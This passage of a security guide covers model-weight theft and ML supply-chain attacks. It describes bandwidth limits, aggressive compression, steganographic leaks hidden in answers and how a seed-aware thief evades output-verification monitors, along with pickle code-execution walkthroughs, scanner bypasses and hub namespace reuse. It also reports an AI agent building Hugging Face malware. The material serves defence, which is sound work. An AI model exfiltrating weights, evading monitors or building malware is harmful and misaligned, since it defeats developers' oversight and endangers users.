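| One adapter | 1.6 GB | 13 seconds | 21 minutes |

In 2025 Anthropic described "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights, without giving a figure in bits per second. It considered these limits more experimental than its other new controls. It hoped eventually to set them so low that even an intruder with deep access would have great difficulty copying out the weights unnoticed. The company also had to learn what data was leaving its systems for this work, which improved detection.

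Outbound limits were the first of the ten weight-security controls listed in Anthropic's February 2026 report. They were still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis of the next edition. But Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the limits are.

Quantization weakens a transfer-rate limit that was sized for the full model. Suppose a team chooses 10 Mbit/s because it expects to notice an intruder within five days and the full model takes 7.5 days to send. The 4-bit copy takes only 1.9 days to send. To regain the original margin, the team would have to cut the limit to 2.5 Mbit/s.

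A thief can also compress the weights much further than a developer would, because the copy does not have to run until the thief has repaired it. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with the closest entries in a shared codebook, encoded the remaining error the same way, rebuilt the model and fine-tuned it. At 1.15 bits per weight, the small model Qwen2-1.5B scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 56.5% for the original. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but from 16 bits per weight it is closer to 14-fold. The fine-tuning used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original pretraining data.

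The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper also suggests that 160-fold compression might work for Llama 3 70B. That figure is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and the team did not run full evaluations of the Llama models. This evidence is too weak to justify planning around 160-fold compression, but planning around the size of the 16-bit file is clearly too optimistic.

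The developer needs a limit on total outgoing traffic as well as on each machine's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server may send 10 Mbit/s, together they can send 100 Gbit/s, enough to move all 810 GB of weights in 65 seconds. The developer also needs an exemption each time it sends a new model to a region or partner, and a thief would look for those exemptions. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its remaining tasks.

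### Weights hidden in answers

An inference server has to send answers to users, however strict the limit on outgoing data. A thief who controls the server can hide parts of the weights in those answers by choosing between plausible words according to a code, a form of steganography. This differs from copying a model by querying it, because the thief already has the weights and uses the answers only to get them off the server.

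Brown and colleagues estimate the time as

days = compressed size in bits / (bits sent per user per day × accounts the thief controls × share of bits that can hide data).

They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights and up to 200,000 accounts that each receive 240,000 bits of text a day, with up to 10% of those bits carrying hidden data. At those upper values, the thief gets 4.8 billion bits a day, enough to extract the uncompressed model in 6,000 days or a copy compressed 32-fold in about 188. If each account also receives one image a day, the compressed copy takes under four days. A company that offers images, audio or video from the same servers therefore gives a thief far more room to hide data than one that offers only text.

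These estimates depend on guesses. The paper assumes a 0.1% daily chance of detection, regardless of how active the thief is. Compressing the weights 32-fold leaves about half a bit per weight, and at that level even Qwen2-1.5B lost around eight points on MMLU.

Developers can check the answers too. The software that picks each token draws its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, prompt and weights, a separate trusted server can work out which token should have appeared. It can process a whole finished answer in parallel, which is cheaper than generating it. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change the result when two tokens are nearly tied, so some mismatches are innocent, and a careful thief hides data among those. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that such checks slow the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200, if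 the service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. (The paper writes "Gb", but the sum works only in gigabytes.)

A later test, reported in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), had more mixed results. Its alarm adds up weak evidence over many responses. When the thief did not know the seed, the alarm caught the attack after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. A thief who knew the seed could restrict the hidden data to near-ties, and in some settings the alarm then missed the attack for all 250 responses. On one model, the missed attack leaked about 0.03 bits per token.

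At that rate, the 203 GB copy would take about 53 trillion tokens, nearly six times the pool of pretraining text AI2 assembled for Olmo 3. A 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000, so the same server should not hold other valuable secrets.

Compressing legitimate answers would allow a lower limit on outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues had a model shorten its answers, then compressed the text to about 3% of its original size. They also had a small model generate ten yes-or-no questions for a stronger one to answer, so only ten bits had to cross the boundary. On grade-school maths, the small model then solved 23% of the problems that it had failed before and that the strongest model could solve. But it solved 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from the extra attempts.

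Anthropic, whose employee Keri Warr co-wrote both papers on detecting hidden weights, has begun using similar checks. In its October 2026 roadmap, the company reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. In May the company doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

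### What a thief can do with the weights

A file of weights does not run on its own. Besides computing power (four 80 GB GPUs for the 4-bit example) and the architecture, which a small configuration file usually records, the thief needs:

- The tokenizer, which converts text into the token numbers that the model learned. With the wrong one, the model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense.
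- Inference code. Free serving software handles common designs, but the thief may have to write code for an unusual one.

The configuration, tokenizer and code are so small that no practical bandwidth limit would stop a thief from copying them. Developers often store them beside the weights for convenience, so a thief who finds the weights doesn't have to search for the other files.

A thief who runs stolen weights escapes the developer's monitoring and can also leave out some of the strongest safeguards, which are separate programs that read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. According to the blog analysis of the August report, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking filters and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. A thief would get the same model by stealing either product's weights, so both need the same storage controls.

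The cost of training away a stolen model's refusals is uncertain. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that fine-tuning would probably remove or bypass safeguards easily. It thought its tests of resistance to misuse might be impossible to pass if it released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune without moderation. These were Anthropic's judgements, not experimental results, and it gave no cost or success rate.

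In the repair experiment by Brown and colleagues, training on a billion tokens restored most of a damaged small model's general ability. They did not test refusals, but changing how an intact model responds should take less training than that, and with LoRA a thief would train only a small fraction of the parameters. A defender should therefore assume that trained-in refusals will not stop a capable thief for long.

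The weights may also become a relatively more attractive target for theft. According to the blog analysis, Anthropic expects this to happen as tighter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get unguarded answers in other ways.

If a copy gets out, a watermark can help show where it came from. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, which is enough to record a time and a data centre. Adding the message took a tenth of a second, and it survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A developer could mark each region's copy differently, but each copy would then have a different cryptographic hash, and someone would have to record them all.

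### An inventory for one model

Anthropic's February inventory groups its models by where they run, how people use them and how capable they are. That suits a risk assessment, but a security team also needs to know which copies exist and who must delete each one.

Heron is a hypothetical model with 405 billion weights. Its developer serves the 4-bit version from four regions of its own and two that belong to cloud partners. Each region has 25 servers, and each server runs two working sets on its eight GPUs. During testing, there are about 460 complete copies of Heron, 450 of them on the serving machines. The deletion dates below are illustrative. The owner is the person who has to confirm that the copy is gone.

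| Copy | Number and size | Owner | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release checkpoint with optimizer state | 1 × 5.67 TB | Training lead | 30 days after release, unless training will resume |
| Temporary conversion files | Up to 810 GB | Release engineer | The same day |
| 16-bit master | 1 × 810 GB | Release manager | At retirement, keep one encrypted offline archive and review it yearly |
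| 4-bit master | 1 × 203 GB | Inference lead | At retirement |
| Storage in the developer's regions | 4 × 203 GB | Inference lead | 14 days after a successor takes all traffic; until then, keep for rollback |
| Storage in partners' regions | 2 × 203 GB | Partner security lead | On the same date, with written confirmation from each partner |
| Server drives | 150 × 203 GB | Operations lead | Within a day of the server leaving Heron's service or rollback pool |
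| GPU memory | 300 × 203 GB | Operations lead | When the serving process stops; then clear the memory |
| Crash files | Varies | Operations lead | After 24 hours, unless an investigator needs them |
| Evaluation copy | 1 × 810 GB | Evaluation lead | When release testing ends |
| Version with fewer refusals, for safety tests | 1 × 810 GB | Red team lead | When testing ends, and within 90 days |
| Customers' adapters | 40 × 1.6 GB | Fine-tuning lead | At the customer's request or at Heron's retirement |
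| Heron Small, a distilled model with 8 billion weights | 1 × 16 GB master | Heron Small's release manager | On its own schedule, with its own inventory |

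## How loading a model file can run code

To use a saved model, a program must first load it by reading the file and rebuilding the model in memory. Some file formats let whoever made the file choose code that runs during loading. That code has the same access as the program that loaded the file. On a training or inference machine, that access usually includes the weights, stored credentials and a connection to the internal network.

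### Pickle files are small programs

Serialization turns objects in memory into a file, and deserialization does the reverse. Python, the main language of machine learning, comes with a serialization format called pickle. PyTorch, the most popular framework for building models, uses pickle in its standard save function. The resulting files often have extensions such as .bin, .pt or .ckpt, which make them look like inert data.

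*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a program for a small virtual machine. The machine runs the file's instructions in order and keeps its working data on a stack. When the program ends, the top item on the stack is the rebuilt object.

Most instructions add a number, a piece of text or a list to the stack. Others import a Python function by name and call it, because many objects can't be rebuilt from plain values alone. Loading an ordinary PyTorch file, for example, calls a function that reassembles a grid of weights from raw bytes. But pickle does not check that the function has anything to do with rebuilding an object, so the file can name almost any function on the machine.

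A file with these five instructions prints a line of text when someone loads it:

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports Python's print function | The function |
| BINUNICODE | Adds the text "Hello from a model file" | The function, the text |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | The function, the arguments |
| REDUCE | Removes both, calls the function with the arguments and adds the result | An empty value |
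| STOP | Returns the top item | Nothing |

The line appears on the screen at the fourth instruction, even though the user never called the print function or opened the result. If print were replaced with a function that runs operating system commands, loading the file would run a command. A file can also make such a call and then rebuild a working model, so the person who loaded it may notice nothing.

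*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) identifies six of pickle's 68 instructions that can lead to code execution. Importing a module can be enough by itself, because Python runs the module's top-level code on import. Legitimate models use these instructions too, so a security team can't reject every file that contains them and has to decide which functions are acceptable.

### Why safetensors has no place for code

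Hugging Face, the company behind the largest model hub, released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file has three parts:

1. Eight bytes that hold one whole number, the length of the description.
2. The description, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It gives the name, number type, shape and position of every array.
3. The raw numbers.

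Suppose a file holds one grid of weights with two rows and three columns, stored as 16-bit numbers. The six numbers take up 12 bytes. The description could be:

`{"layer1.up.weight":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,12]}}`

This description is 72 characters long, so the first eight bytes hold the number 72 and the whole file is 8 + 72 + 12 = 92 bytes. The loader reads the length and the description, then copies bytes 0 to 12 of the remainder into a grid of the stated shape. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. If someone wrote a command into the description, the loader would treat it as the name of an array.

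A safetensors loader can still have bugs, such as failing to check that a position lies inside the file. But an attacker would have to find one, whereas calling functions is a documented feature of pickle.

The format's simplicity limits what it can store. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, point out that safetensors cannot store a model's architecture or the current state of training. The architecture has to come from separate code. Pickle makes it easy to save the parts of a training checkpoint that are not arrays, such as the step counter. With safetensors, a developer can store the arrays, including the optimizer's running averages, and put the rest in a JSON file, but someone has to write and maintain the code to do this.

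Models released in the safer safetensors format can still come with pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with a pickle file of training settings beside the weights. An engineer who sees safetensors files in a folder still has to check the other files there.

### How common unsafe formats are

In March 2024, Casey and colleagues checked the contents of model files in 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face to identify each file's format. Of 22,834 files, 13,466 (59%) used formats that they classed as unsafe.

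That class is broad enough to include 2,357 NumPy files, which normally hold plain arrays, and 1,919 files in ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. The paper's attack on ONNX worked only if the victim extracted a command from the file's metadata and ran it. Counting only pickle and formats built directly on it gives 8,604 files, or 38%.

The team also inserted a harmless payload into 10,528 files and got it to run in 96% of them. This confirms that someone who can replace such a file can run code, but does not show that the original files were dangerous. The team looked for real attacks by loading 12,973 models in a container and recording what each one did. Fourteen were malicious. Nine opened a connection that gave an outsider control of a command line, and the other five looked like experiments or pranks.

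A year later, Kellas and colleagues counted repositories instead of files. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model. Users downloaded those repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month. Most of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may have loaded only the safer file. But repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month. The two studies counted different things, so comparing them does not show whether pickle's share rose or fell.

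### Restricted loading and its flaws

Dropping pickle would have broken many existing models, so PyTorch's developers added a restricted mode in version 1.13, which programmers turned on by setting `weights_only=True`. This mode replaces the general pickle machine with one that permits only a short list of functions. If a file contains an instruction to import anything else, loading stops with an error before the function can run. Version 2.6 made this mode the default.

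Some legitimate models need functions that are not on the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted mode would block. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. When users complain, the developers of a library sometimes turn the restriction off in their own code. The language library Flair does this, so a researcher with a recent version of PyTorch who has never changed a security setting can still load a Flair model without protection.

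The restricted mode has also had serious flaws. In April 2025, the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. In a report reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), Zhou noted that PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected versions up to 2.5.1, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Teams that followed the official advice on those versions were exposed until they upgraded to 2.6.

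A second flaw became public in January 2026. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes it as memory corruption that could lead to code execution. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, which also credits Zhou, the restricted mode did not check some instructions properly or compare an array's declared size with the data stored. A list of permitted functions does not prevent this kind of attack, because the flaw is in the code that interprets the instructions. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.

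Versions 2.6 to 2.9 have the restricted mode on by default but contain the second flaw, so "safe by default" does not guarantee that a version is safe. Debian, a Linux distribution, lists its packaged version 2.6.0 as vulnerable in *CVE-2026-24747*.

### A separate policy for each library

PyTorch uses one list for every model, which is too short for some libraries. Kellas and colleagues built a tool called PickleBall that works out a list for each library from its source code. It starts with the class, or type of object, that the library's loading function should return, and repeats these steps:

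1. If the class names a function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall permits that function and adds the types of its arguments to a queue.
2. If it does not, PickleBall permits the class itself and queues its subclasses and the types of the values it contains.
3. PickleBall takes the next class from the queue and stops when none are left.

The result is a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. If a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore still load when its file contains an unlisted item that the program never uses, such as a record of training settings.

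In tests on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries, PickleBall blocked all the malicious models and correctly loaded 201 (79.8%) of the harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted mode also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 harmless ones. PickleBall's gain came from four libraries whose models the restricted mode had blocked entirely. Among those four, PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 Flair models but only 15 of 51 from the image recognition library YOLOv11.

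The perfect blocking score is weaker evidence than it seems. Scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two. All 84 called functions that a model has no reason to use. An attacker who knew the policy could instead try to combine permitted functions to do harm. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out.

### Why scanners miss files

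Scanners examine a model file and report whether it seems dangerous. Most search for imports on a blocklist of risky functions. The table shows how several tools performed on the PickleBall models or, in the tests by Ohayon and colleagues, on a nearly identical set.

| Tool | Malicious files stopped | Harmless files wrongly stopped | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 100% | 37.7% | Kellas and colleagues |
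| PickleBall | 100% | 20.2% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelScan, a scanner | 89.3% | 6.3% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelTracer, the 2024 tracer | 52.4% | 0% | Kellas and colleagues |
| Picklescan, a scanner | 97.2% | 7.5% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| SafePickle, a trained classifier | 93.0% | 39.2% | Ohayon and colleagues |

ModelScan missed nine malicious files. Five used functions not on its blocklist, and three brought in more code while loading, which a tool that only reads the file cannot follow. ModelTracer, which Casey and colleagues built to record what a model does, missed 40 because it did not treat reading and writing files as suspicious.

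The security company ReversingLabs described a more basic problem in 2025, after finding two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not marked as unsafe. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but the pickle loader runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking the whole file. A damaged file could therefore cause an error in the scanner and still run harmful code before loading failed. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours and changed the scanner.

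An attack can succeed even when the model file fails to load. A researcher who sees the error will probably assume the download was corrupt and try another copy. The security team should treat a load error from an unfamiliar pickle file as a possible compromise.

Scanners also raise many false alarms for each malicious file they catch, because malicious files are rare. Suppose 10,000 files include 11 malicious ones, roughly the rate that Casey and colleagues found. At the rates in the table, ModelScan would catch about ten of them and wrongly flag about 634 harmless files, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false. Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face were false alarms. A researcher who sees that many false alarms will learn to ignore the warnings.

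Ohayon and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of error with machine learning. Their tool, SafePickle, calculates what fraction of a file's instructions are of each type, ignoring function names, and gives those fractions to a classifier, a small model trained on 648 harmless and 79 malicious files. They reported an F1 score of 90.01%, compared with 62.75% for the best existing scanner. The F1 score combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

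SafePickle's score of 90.01% is not comparable with the scanners' scores, which count malicious files only. The published detection rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which SafePickle caught 14 of the malicious files and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. That gives an F1 of 82% for malicious files, and 90.01% matches the average of that score and the equivalent score for harmless files. SafePickle still scores higher than the scanners on this data, but 16 malicious files is a small sample.

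SafePickle did worse on the PickleBall models when trained only on its own data. The paper reports an F1 of 81.22% for SafePickle on this test and 76.09% for PickleBall, but the rates in the table give SafePickle an F1 of about 59%. Picklescan caught more of the malicious files than SafePickle and raised far fewer false alarms. SafePickle's clearest success was detecting all nine files built to defeat scanners.

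Results also depend on what a tester counts as an alarm. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue that ModelScan reported and found that it flagged every harmless file in the PickleBall set, whereas Kellas and colleagues recorded only 6.3%. A team choosing a scanner should test it on its own files, with the settings the team plans to use.

### Code that comes with the weights

Safetensors holds only numbers, so the loading program needs code for the model's architecture. Popular libraries include code for common architectures. For a new one, the publisher can put Python files in the model's repository, along with a configuration file that specifies which ones the library should use. Hugging Face's libraries download and run these files if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. This is the same as running a stranger's program, even if the weights are in a safe format.

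Bugs can bypass that option. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on flaws that Zafran Security found in Diffusers, a library for image generation models with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one case, it made two requests to the repository, and the repository's owner could change the contents in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them. Security engineers know this as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Hugging Face fixed the reported flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

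A milder fault affected Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) explains that some versions saved a repository's Python file to disk before asking for consent. A publisher could therefore put code of their choosing on a user's disk, although the library still asked before running it.

A chat template can also contain code. It arranges a conversation into the exact text layout that the model learned in training, and developers usually write it in Jinja, a small programming language for filling in text. If a server runs a malicious template without a sandbox, the template may be able to run commands there.

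A template can also do harm without running any commands itself. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. The main campaign used GGUF, a format that combines weights and a chat template in one file. The attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows after the weights, and later changed the template so that the model would print a command to unpack it. Loading the model did not run the hidden program. A user had to copy and run the command, or an AI agent with command-line access had to run it. The "2400+ victims" in the title refers to the five models' 2,428 downloads, not to a count of infected computers.

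Some formats allow code inside the model's layers. Keras, another machine learning framework, has a "Lambda" layer that can contain any function, and loading a file that contains a malicious function could run it. According to Casey and colleagues, Keras versions above 2.13 require the function's definition to be in the program that loads the model, though an attacker can supply that program too.

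One attack in November 2026 combined several of these methods. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by the security company JFrog on a fake Llama model whose custom code, chat template and two pickle files were all malicious. PyTorch's restricted mode would have blocked the pickle files, and the sandbox in Transformers would have blocked the template. Neither would have stopped the custom code once a user had set `trust_remote_code`.

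The payload collected passwords and access tokens from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Many research machines contact that site all day, so the traffic would not have looked unusual. The AI agent that built the model published its own keys when it tested the payload on its own machine. Five hours later, the same account posted a model that had custom code but no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

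### Pickle messages between machines

Pickle is also convenient for sending objects between Python programs over a network. Training and inference systems do this constantly because their work is spread over many machines. A malicious message can run code on the receiving machine just as a malicious file can, but it never reaches the disk, so a file scanner will not detect it.

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics software, had this flaw (CVE-2026-25874, severity 9.3). A robot running LeRobot sends camera images and other observations to a server, which runs a model and sends back actions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the robot and the server both loaded pickle data from unencrypted, unauthenticated connections. Anyone who could reach the server's network port could run commands on the server.

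The code contained comments that silenced a security tool's warnings about those calls. A researcher reported the problem in December 2025, and the maintainers replied in January that this part of the code was experimental and needed to be almost completely rewritten. The project's technical lead, Steven Palma, said that LeRobot had mostly been a tool for research and prototypes, so secure deployment had not been a strong focus. When the flaw became public in April 2026, the team was planning a fix for version 0.6.0.

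In November 2025, the security company Oligo described the same mistake in several open-source inference servers for language models. It had spread as developers copied code from one project to another, so a team that fixes one server should search its other systems for the same code.

Developers often let machines accept pickle messages from each other because they are on an internal network. This is risky in an AI cluster, where one compromised machine may be able to send messages to thousands of others. During reinforcement learning, some of those machines run code written by the model. It is safer to send plain data in a fixed structure and to require each machine to prove its identity before another accepts its messages.

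### What is familiar and what is new

Security engineers have dealt with unsafe deserialization in Java and PHP for years, and researchers have warned about pickle for more than a decade. An experienced engineer will also know that blocklists are incomplete and that a check is useless if the program later loads something other than what was checked.

Security professionals are less familiar with how researchers work. Most companies can treat a program that loads serialized objects from strangers as a bug to fix, but machine learning researchers download unfamiliar models every day to compare, fine-tune or take apart. They often do this on machines with expensive GPUs, internal data and credentials for shared storage. Forbidding it would stop much of their work.

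Internal files carry a similar risk. If a developer saves checkpoints with pickle and loads them without restriction, anyone who can write to the checkpoint folder can run code on the next machine that loads a checkpoint from it. Large training runs restart automatically, so the code could run within hours without anyone opening the file manually. Access reviewers who treat write permission on the folder as only the ability to change data will underestimate the risk.

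### The order of defences

Choosing a safe file format comes first because it removes the problem instead of trying to detect it. A developer should save its own weights as safetensors and accept outside models in that format where available. If a model exists only as pickle, someone has to convert it, which means loading the pickle file once. That should happen on a temporary machine with no credentials or network access, and only the safetensors file should leave it. Conversion removes executable code but not harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

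Isolation comes second, because it also limits the damage from custom code, templates and unknown bugs. Researchers can test unfamiliar models on machines that cannot reach the company's weights or its main storage. These machines need to download from model hubs but seldom need to publish there, so a proxy can allow downloads and block uploads. Such a proxy would have stopped the payload in the November attack from sending anything to its author's repository. Teams should run custom code only after someone has read it, and should pin the model to the revision that person read.

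The company should use restricted loading for its remaining pickle files. It needs PyTorch 2.10 or later, and should search its code and the libraries it uses for places that turn the restriction off. When a researcher asks to add a function to the permitted list, the reviewer should consider that approval would let every file loaded this way call that function.

The last measure is scanning, which takes little effort and catches careless or well-known attacks. But a clean result does not justify loading a file on a machine with valuable access. The team should block any file the scanner cannot read, and record the cryptographic hash of each file that passes so the loading software can refuse a file that has changed since the scan.

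## Public model hubs and the origin of downloaded models

Safe loading protects the machine that opens a model file, but it does not establish who made the model or whether it is the one the researcher meant to download. Outside models usually come from a model hub, where anyone can open an account and publish under almost any name that isn't taken.

### What happens when code requests a model

A model on Hugging Face has a two-part name, Author/ModelName. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the fictional example AIOrg/Translator_v1, where AIOrg is the account and Translator_v1 the model. Each model is a repository in git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code. Every change to it creates a commit, a recorded version with its own hash. When a program requests a model by name, this happens:

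1. The library sends the name to the hub. If the owner has moved the model to another account, the hub redirects the request there.
2. The hub finds the right commit. By default this is the latest one on the branch called "main", according to Hugging Face's download guide. A programmer can set the `revision` parameter to choose a different branch, a tag (a label for one version) or a commit hash. The publisher can later point a branch or tag at other files, but a commit hash always means the same files.
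3. The library downloads what it needs, which for a language model is the configuration, the tokenizer and the weights, often in several pieces. Some functions download the whole repository instead, including files that nobody will load.
4. The library stores the files in a cache on the local disk, so that the next request need not download them again.

An investigator can use the cache to see which revisions of a model a machine downloaded. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the "refs" folder records the 40-character commit hash behind each branch or tag the machine requested, and the "snapshots" folder has a subfolder for each downloaded revision. The files are in "blobs", each named after its hash, and the snapshots only link to them. If a publisher corrects a typo in the description of a 16 GB model, the machine gets a new snapshot without downloading the 16 GB again.

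Those file names are weaker evidence than they look. If several researchers share a cache to save space, anyone with write access can replace a file's contents without changing its name. A security team has to recompute the hash to detect the change.

One request can also download files from several repositories. An adapter's configuration names its base model, which the library may also download. A configuration can point to Python code in a different account's repository. That repository has its own history, so pinning the model's revision does not pin the code. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a separate setting for pinning the code.

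### Where the comparison with software packages fails

Most security engineers have dealt with package registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python, and much of that experience carries over.

| | Package registry | Model hub |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Often one word, such as "requests" on PyPI | Account and model |
| Default version | Latest numbered release, whose files normally stay fixed | Whatever is on "main" at that moment |
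| Dependencies | Package metadata lists them | The publisher may or may not name the base model and data |
| Review | Anyone can compare the source code of two versions | Anyone can read the configuration and code, but not the meaning of the weights |
| Rebuilding | Others can often rebuild the package from source and compare | Others would have to repeat the training |

Engineers need to change some habits because of the differences in naming, versions and dependencies. The differences in the last two rows remove checks that engineers rely on. An engineer can read what changed between two versions of a suspicious package, but cannot review a change in weights that way.

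Rebuilding a model to check its downloaded weights is also impractical, because it would take the same data in the same order, the same code, very similar hardware and the full cost of the run. Meta's engineers can repeat a few training steps and expect identical checkpoints, but they own the cluster and the data. Many publishers of open models never release their training data. Users of downloaded weights therefore depend much more on knowing who made them than users of open-source code do.

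### Lookalike names

The two-part name helps only if the user checks the account as well as the model. *TypoSmart* (2025), a study of deceptive names across registries, classes Hugging Face's names as hierarchical, unlike PyPI's, which have a single level. On a hierarchical registry, an attacker can copy a model's name exactly and publish it under an account with a plausible name.

The reported figure of 1,574 suspicious models on Hugging Face probably comes from *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It is not a reliable count of attacks, because a model's name can resemble a famous one for innocent reasons. For example, people who fine-tune or compress a model usually keep most of its name.

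In a case from May 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the AI security company HiddenLayer found password-stealing malware in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository deliberately imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. A tool that looks for swapped letters could easily have missed it because the account name was not a misspelling of "openai".

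The repository was also among the most popular on the site. It showed more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated. A researcher who chooses the most downloaded of several similar models is relying on a number that an attacker can inflate.

Hugging Face can verify that an organisation controls a particular web domain. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations, or 3.2%, were verified, though the share may well have changed since. When so few are verified, a user can infer almost nothing from a missing badge, because nearly all honest publishers lack one too.

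### Names that change hands

A correct name can also become dangerous later. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, its name goes back into the pool of available names, and a stranger can register it and recreate the old models' addresses. Unit 42 described this in 2025 and called it model namespace reuse. (PyPI has had a similar problem with the names of deleted packages.)

Whether users notice the danger depends on what the original owner did. If the owner deleted the account without moving the model, requests for it fail, and somebody probably notices. If the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, the hub redirects old requests and they keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old address, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's files. They see no outage, so they have no reason to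 check their code.

Unit 42 tested this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each platform, the researchers registered one of these account names, uploaded a model with a hidden payload and deployed it. Both times they gained control of the environment running the model. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited scope, while on Azure they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud account.

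Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocking them. But the researchers found vulnerable references in thousands of open-source projects, often in places that dependency tools do not check, such as default arguments, example notebooks and documentation. They also found affected models on Kaggle, Google's data science site. A company can therefore receive a replaced model through a cloud catalogue without contacting Hugging Face.

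### Conversion services and stolen tokens

Hugging Face has offered a service that converts pickle models to safetensors and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. In February 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an outsider could take over the service by giving it a malicious model, because the service had to load the pickle file to convert it. The outsider could then have proposed changes to other people's repositories in the service's name, and owners had reason to trust those proposals. This was a researchers' demonstration, but the same risk applies to any shared converter, including a developer's own. If one machine converts models for everyone and keeps its credentials between jobs, one malicious model can affect all the later ones.

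Access tokens, which let a program act for an account without a password, create a more ordinary risk. Someone who steals a token with write permission can publish a new version of a genuine model under the same name. Everyone who then requests "main" receives that version, even if they checked the account carefully.

In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets stored in Spaces, the applications that people host on its site. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reports that the company urged users to replace their tokens. The company also made fine-grained tokens the default and decided to abolish tokens that belonged to whole organisations. A fine-grained token can grant selected rights to selected repositories, so a training job that only downloads one model doesn't need a token that can also change other models.

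According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, organisations can also limit each member's role, and the hub scans every commit for leaked passwords and keys. These measures reduce the damage from a stolen token but do not help a user distinguish the owner's upload from a thief's.

### Flagged models that stay in use

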